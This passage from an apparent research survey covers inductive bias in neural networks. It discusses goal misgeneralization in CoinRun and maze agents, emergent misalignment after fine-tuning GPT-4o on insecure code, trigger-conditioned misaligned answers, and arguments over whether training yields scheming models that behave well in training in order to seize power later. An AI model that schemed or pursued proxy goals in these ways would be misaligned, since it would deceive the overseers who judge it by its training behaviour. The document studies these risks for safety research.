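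An SAE has to learn its dictionary and coefficients, whereas a network's own neurons already provide both. The trained weights fix the vectors, and the network computes the coefficients as it runs, so researchers can read them off without training a second model. They could not recover the coefficients from the residual stream alone, because 458,752 vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a null space of at least 454,656 dimensions. Reading them from the network avoids the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, although two separately trained networks might still have different neurons.

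In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) also expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons of the MLP, a part of each transformer layer, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Superposition among neurons is possible in principle. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features, which would take 200 neurons without sharing, and it handled more features than it had neurons. How much real transformers do this is an empirical question.

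Even if every unit has a clear meaning, the weights between units can be hard to interpret because the residual stream is narrow. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features in different layers connect through this stream, so two unrelated features can have a large weight between them just because their directions overlap. Some of these weights never matter because the two features are never active together, but someone reading the weights as a circuit diagram could mistake them for part of the computation.

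### Copies in wide layers

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite in wide image networks, where the last hidden layer had many more neurons than it needed.

Doimo and colleagues kept a random group of neurons from a network's last layer, removed the others, and tested the network without retraining. In a CIFAR10 network with 512 neurons in that layer, about 100 were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. A linear map from such a group could also reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors looked like independent noise. The researchers call these groups clones.

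The parameters are redundant because the output layer can shift weight between groups with almost no effect on the function, at least for inputs like the training data. The groups are a noisy version of the duplicated features in the section on frames.

The smallest-l2 rule splits weight equally among copies of a signal, which is useful because the copies are noisy. If k neurons carry the same signal, each with independent noise of typical size σ, the equal split reduces the noise to σ/√k. The smallest-l1 rule could instead rely on a single noisy neuron. In the experiments, the gap between test error and its limit shrank at the same rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the width.

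Clones did not appear in networks trained without weight decay. In a linear output layer, weight decay removes the part of the random starting weights that doesn't affect the training outputs, which would help with the averaging. This can't be the only reason weight decay matters, because without it the differences between groups of neurons were also much more correlated. Width can also help without clones. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained without weight decay improved with width, at a rate of one over the width.

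The clones also formed only when the network fitted its training data exactly. On CIFAR10, the full network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data. Over the next 20 passes, random groups of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, and test error fell slightly. On ImageNet, a network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer still misclassified about 8% of the training images, and Doimo and colleagues found no clones. Large language models do not usually fit their training text exactly either, so these results give no reason to expect clones in them.

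## Which behaviours and objectives the results predict

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on new inputs of the same kind as the training data, but questions about a model's objectives usually concern inputs of a different kind. Two policies, or rules that map what an agent observes to what it does, can act identically in every training situation but differently elsewhere. Both then earn the same training score, so which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias.

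Different selection rules can give different results even in a linear model. Suppose an agent scores each place by a weighted sum of the outputs of a wall detector and a coin detector, then heads for the place with the highest score. In training, the coin is always next to the wall. The wall detector outputs 2 there, the coin detector outputs 1, and the target score is 1, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit. In a new level where the coin is away from the wall, the wall scores 2w₁ and the coin scores w₂.

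| Selection rule | One coin detector | Nine copies of the coin detector |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest l2 norm | Wall 0.8, coin 0.2 | Wall 0.31, coin 0.69 |
| Factored weights from a tiny start | Wall 1, coin 0 | Wall 1, coin 0 |
| Random Gaussian weights that fit | Wall scores higher in 63% of draws | Wall scores higher in 45% of draws |

As in the earlier examples, the copies reverse the smallest-l2 choice but not the factored one, and they change the probabilities for random draws. For an agent that sees images through a deep network, nobody knows how many copies there are or what corresponds to the readings 2 and 1, so none of the rules yet gives a firm prediction.

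### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a case of this kind with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the coin instead of giving it labelled examples. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and made its way competently to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one.

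A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), compared such an agent with one that chose at random among three rightward moves. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the random one in 55.50%. This small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and doing so in more levels improved it further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

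These changes work at least partly by altering which policies fit the training data. If running right misses a randomly placed coin 44.5% of the time, as the random agent did, it fails in about 0.9% of the mixed levels. The chance that it succeeds in all of 1,000 such levels is about 1 in 7,600. Guess and check would therefore be more likely to select the intended policy even if running right started with several thousand times as much volume. Reinforcement learning works differently from guess and check, but under it the mixed levels also reward going after the coin.

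An agent can keep relying on a proxy that no longer matches the goal perfectly. In a maze version of the experiment, the cheese the agent had to find was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

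Parts of the same agent can also learn different goals. The training method used an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", although both were trained on the same levels and rewards.

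Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn proxies that use simpler features or bring more frequent rewards. In one task, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, but each chest required a key. After training in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, they made detours to collect every key, even in mazes where half the keys were useless. Picking up keys may have been easier to learn because it happened more often than the reward. That would be an effect of the training path, whereas a preference for simple features could also come from volume or norm. The experiments do not separate these explanations, because every agent was trained with gradients.

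### Goals left over from earlier training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line and then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour when they used crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in several colours. Both groups trained agents on images of mazes with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so a general preference for either shape or colour can't explain both results. The particular shapes and colours probably matter. Brown and Young found, for instance, that crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest.

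Their main subject was the effect of training history. They trained 108 agents in one or two stages, each with its own goal object, and then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used for the scoring. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though training had never required them to choose between two objects.

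Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained extra value, and the second goal's new feature gained less than it would have without the overlap. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

Gradient descent on a linear model produces the same patterns. Suppose an object's score is the sum of one weight for its colour and one for its shape, and each training stage adjusts the weights until the goal object scores 1.

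| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both goals together | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the second row, the first stage leaves the red weight at 0.5, so a red cross already scores 0.5 when the second stage begins. Gradient descent splits the missing 0.5 equally between red and cross. The diamond weight doesn't change, because no diamonds appear in this stage. Training on both goals together from zero gives the smallest weights that fit both. Training in sequence gives the weights that fit the second goal and are closest to where the first stage stopped, so the smallest-norm rule predicts the wrong preferences unless we measure the norm from that point.

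Brown and Young developed a model with only a few parameters that matched their agents' choices well. It also amounts to a series of projections onto the fits for each training stage. Language models are also trained in stages, including pretraining on text, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Their objectives could similarly depend on the order of the stages, though experiments in small mazes cannot establish that.

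### When a simpler policy beats a better one

The corner-seeking agents with imperfect proxies also raise the possibility that a learner might prefer a simple policy even when a more complex one earns more reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) study this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* by extending singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best achievable. The trade-off between fit and volume keeps the same form, so with little data, a Bayesian learner can favour a policy with higher regret if its learning coefficient is low enough.

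They tested the idea with a simulated mouse on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random place in the rest. A typical training run went through three phases, with long plateaus and rapid changes between them. The table gives the average learning coefficient estimated in each phase over 25 runs.

| Phase | Behaviour | Learning coefficient |
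|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 |

At each transition, regret fell and the coefficient rose. An agent whose training stopped in the second phase would look like it had misgeneralized its goal, even though it had trained on many episodes with the cheese elsewhere.

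The coefficients of the last two phases differ by about 203. By the formula, a Bayesian learner would favour the second policy up to about 20,000 episodes if that policy's regret were 0.1 higher, and up to about 252,000 if it were only 0.01 higher. Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely gradient training follows Bayesian learning. Their theorem also needs an extra condition at non-optimal policies, which would have to be checked in each case.

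The order of the phases does not by itself show that volume is responsible, because gradient descent on factored matrices also learns simple solutions first, and volume plays no part in that. The third phase does point to redundancy, however, because the estimated coefficient slowly fell while the policy hardly changed. The parameters were apparently drifting towards settings with more freedom that gave nearly the same behaviour.

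In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the trade-off to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. They argue that even if the data specified the intended behaviour perfectly, training could instead produce a simpler rule that agrees with it on all but a few examples.

Suppose the simple rule has a learning coefficient 20 lower than the intended behaviour, and each exception adds 5 to the simple rule's total loss. If one example in 1,000 is an exception, the formula favours the simple rule until there are about 43,000 examples, including 43 exceptions. If one in 100,000 is an exception, it favours the simple rule until there are about 6.3 million examples, including 63 exceptions. The outcome depends mainly on how many exceptions the learner has seen, and much less on the total amount of data. A set of 100,000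 CoinRun levels with 2% of the coins moved would contain 2,000 exceptions, which may be why such a small percentage had a large effect.

The argument assumes that the intended behaviour is the more complex of the two. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect this for human values, which involve many rules, edge cases and fine distinctions. If the intended behaviour were simpler, fit and volume would both favour it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also describe transformers that first approached a simple solution that generalized, then moved to a complex one that memorized. In that case, the simple solution was the better one. Like Elliott and colleagues, they acknowledge that gradient training need not find the parameters a Bayesian learner favours.

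Changing the training objective can also give exceptions more influence. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes average reward, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies minimizing the expected regret in the worst environment. If a proxy policy has a regret of 1 in 1% of levels and 0 in the others, its average regret is 0.01, so a learner that gets within 0.05 of the optimum may stop there. Its worst-case regret is 1, so a learner that gets within 0.05 of the lowest possible worst-case regret cannot end at this policy. The paper proves that approximate training on average reward permits goal misgeneralization and that approximate minimax training does not. In its gridworld experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the minimax policy. The approach still needs some levels in which the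 proxy fails.

If two solutions fit the data equally well, the number of exceptions is zero and only the learning coefficients matter. With 10,000 examples, a coefficient lower by 1 makes a solution about 10,000 times as probable for a Bayesian learner, ignoring constants. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used this to influence which of two algorithms a transformer learned for classifying sequences of brackets. One algorithm checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both classified all the training sequences correctly, but a closing bracket followed by an opening one passes only the second check.

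Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the learning coefficient of each algorithm. They then reweighted the examples to raise the coefficient of the algorithm they did not want and trained new models. The share of models that learned each algorithm shifted as predicted. This is better evidence for the role of volume than the phases in the gridworld, because they used the coefficients to design an intervention. However, the influential examples were almost nested or almost balanced sequences, and emphasizing them could also have changed the training path directly. A Bayesian learner would also choose one algorithm nearly every time unless the coefficients were very close. If separate training runs often end with different algorithms, their starting weights must matter as well.

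### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can leave a similar choice open in a language model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

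The training data were compatible both with a model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved as before and with one that gave harmful answers much more widely. Training produced something closer to the second. The result depended on the requests in the data as well as the answers. Training on the same code did not cause similar misalignment when the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes the intent the answers seem to express.

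Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so the smallest-norm prediction applies to the change in the weights. In a linear model, gradient descent finds the smallest change that fits the new data, and this change also affects the outputs for inputs with similar features, as measured by the kernel. Suppose coding requests share a strong feature with all requests for help and have only a weak feature of their own. The smallest change would then act mostly through the shared feature and affect answers to other requests too, as the wall got most of the weight in the first example.

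The most direct test of this would compare the weight changes needed for the narrow and broad solutions. Soligo and co-authors made such a comparison in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that the broad solution was much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. This is the direction the norm argument predicts. The comparison also means that a narrow solution exists, so a limit on what the network can express does not explain the broad misalignment.

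Zhang and colleagues looked for a better-behaved solution by fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. No run had meaningfully better alignment at an equal or lower training loss. All the runs started from the same pretrained model and used gradient methods, so they could have missed narrow solutions that these methods rarely reach.

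Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning method, LoRA, may have contributed to the preference. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each a product of two thin trainable matrices. This factored parameterization restricts the change in each matrix to low rank. A broad shift in behaviour might need fewer directions than one that depends on the subject, but they did not compare LoRA with training all the weights.

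*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misalignment spreads to similar inputs. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the average activation for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

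The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how predictable single answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. With three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for harmful answers and could explain the correlation. It does not explain the result for the insecure code, where closer prompts were not more open-ended.

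The type of prompt also had a large effect. Rewriting the training data in another format without changing its content, such as turning medical advice into code, lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues likewise found more misalignment when they asked for answers in a format close to that of the training data.

A kernel that depends on the pretrained network's features would explain these results without requiring every dataset to activate the same "misalignment" feature. Li and colleagues found further evidence against such a feature. They extracted a direction associated with misalignment from a model fine-tuned on insecure code, and removing it from the activations of a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. However, datasets with similar formats gave similar directions, so some of the misalignment may have a common form.

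Some reported effects may have simpler causes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that most of this effect depended on a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Length was another feature that training could use to fit the data, though the researchers had not intended it to carry information.

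### Counting the goals that lead to scheming

A much-discussed argument about advanced AI is an attempt to predict objectives by counting them. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith uses the term "schemers" for models that behave well in training in order to gain power later for some other goal.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. The model could do well because it values the coins, the reward itself, or something closely tied to the coins. Each of these is a fairly specific goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would help with nearly all of them. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer than to behave well for other reasons, so, other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer.

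Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and has doubts about its last step. Gradient descent may favour one kind of model over another, in which case the number of each kind matters less. He compares this to guessing where someone went to dinner when there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The ratio is a poor guide if the person prefers Mexican food. He also points out that large ratios may be easy to overcome. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each training step could halve the possibilities, 100 steps could cancel the difference.

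He puts more weight on what he calls the hazy counting argument. Many different goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good account of why training would avoid it. He describes this version as informal and unprincipled.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those problems give wrong answers to most other problems, but the trained network generalized.

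They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. Its predictions depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For a die, the principle gives the right answer if we list the six faces, but if we list all the angles at which the die could come to rest, it predicts that the die will often balance on a corner.

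Their addition example is a no-free-lunch count, which includes each function once. Counting parameter settings instead can favour generalization, as it did in the random networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues. So the reply refutes treating counts of functions or goals as probabilities, but a supporter of the scheming argument can still count parameter settings.

That version requires knowing how much volume each goal has, as well as how many goals there are, and nobody has measured that volume for any goal. Suppose a million goals lead to scheming and only one leads to honest good behaviour, but each scheming goal needs 30 more two-valued weights to be set in a particular way. Each scheming goal then has about a billionth of the volume of the honest goal, and the million together have about a thousandth. If each scheming goal needs only 10 more weights to be set, the million together have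 nearly 1,000 times the volume of the honest one.

Successful generalization is also weaker evidence against scheming than Belrose and Pope suggest. The narrow-teacher theorem and ordinary test sets concern new inputs from the same source as the training data. A network that had memorized its examples would fail on these inputs, but a schemer would do well, because by assumption it behaves well in training situations. The CoinRun agent handled new levels like its training levels but ran past the coin when the coin was moved. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites evidence that training performance predicts test performance on a wide range of tasks, even when the test data look fairly different. This evidence is more relevant, but it does not cover situations where a model could gain by behaving differently.

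Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. They think a network learns many habits that depend on context, and that a goal is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. The network need not have a separate part that holds the goal and could just as well hold another. The CoinRun agent fits this description, since its actor and critic had learned different things. Brown and Young's agents fit it less neatly, because one list of scores predicted most of their choices between new pairs of objects. Those scores also summarize behaviour, so a summary of this kind can be accurate outside training.

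A related argument is that, since so many goals would lead to scheming, some may be simpler than any goal that leads to honest good behaviour, and training might select one of those because it is simpler. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would free up very few parameters. A model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward in any case, so a simpler goal removes only some of the parameters needed to point to the right concept. Pointing to one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, this is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

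Whether such a saving is negligible depends on the selection rule. If simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, then the saving should be measured as a fraction of the network, and 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. Under the largest-volume rule, the absolute number matters, because fixing 50 more two-valued weights divides the volume by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, however large the rest of the network is. Carlsmith notes that a schemer might also need extra parameters to reason about when to behave well and when to stop, and these would count in the same way. If it needed 100 more weights for this, they would more than cancel a saving of 50.

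Belrose and Pope expect inductive bias to work against scheming. Trained networks tend to compute functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being tested. Training can overcome this bias if the data reward a sharp change. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned gave misaligned answers only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. The training data included the trigger, so the result does not show that a network would learn to switch its behaviour this way without data that rewarded it.

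All these counts treat training as a draw from the whole parameter space, but fine-tuning and later reinforcement learning start from a pretrained network and change it step by step. Carlsmith doubts that one can ignore this path, which is partly why he is sceptical of predictions based on simplicity alone. He gives the example of a model that learns to collect gold coins. If simplicity alone decided the outcome, and maximizing hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, the model should end up trying to maximize hydrogen, even if hydrogen had played no part in its training. Brown and Young's results support his doubt about ignoring the path, at least for small agents, whose preferences depended on which goals they had learned earlier and in what order.
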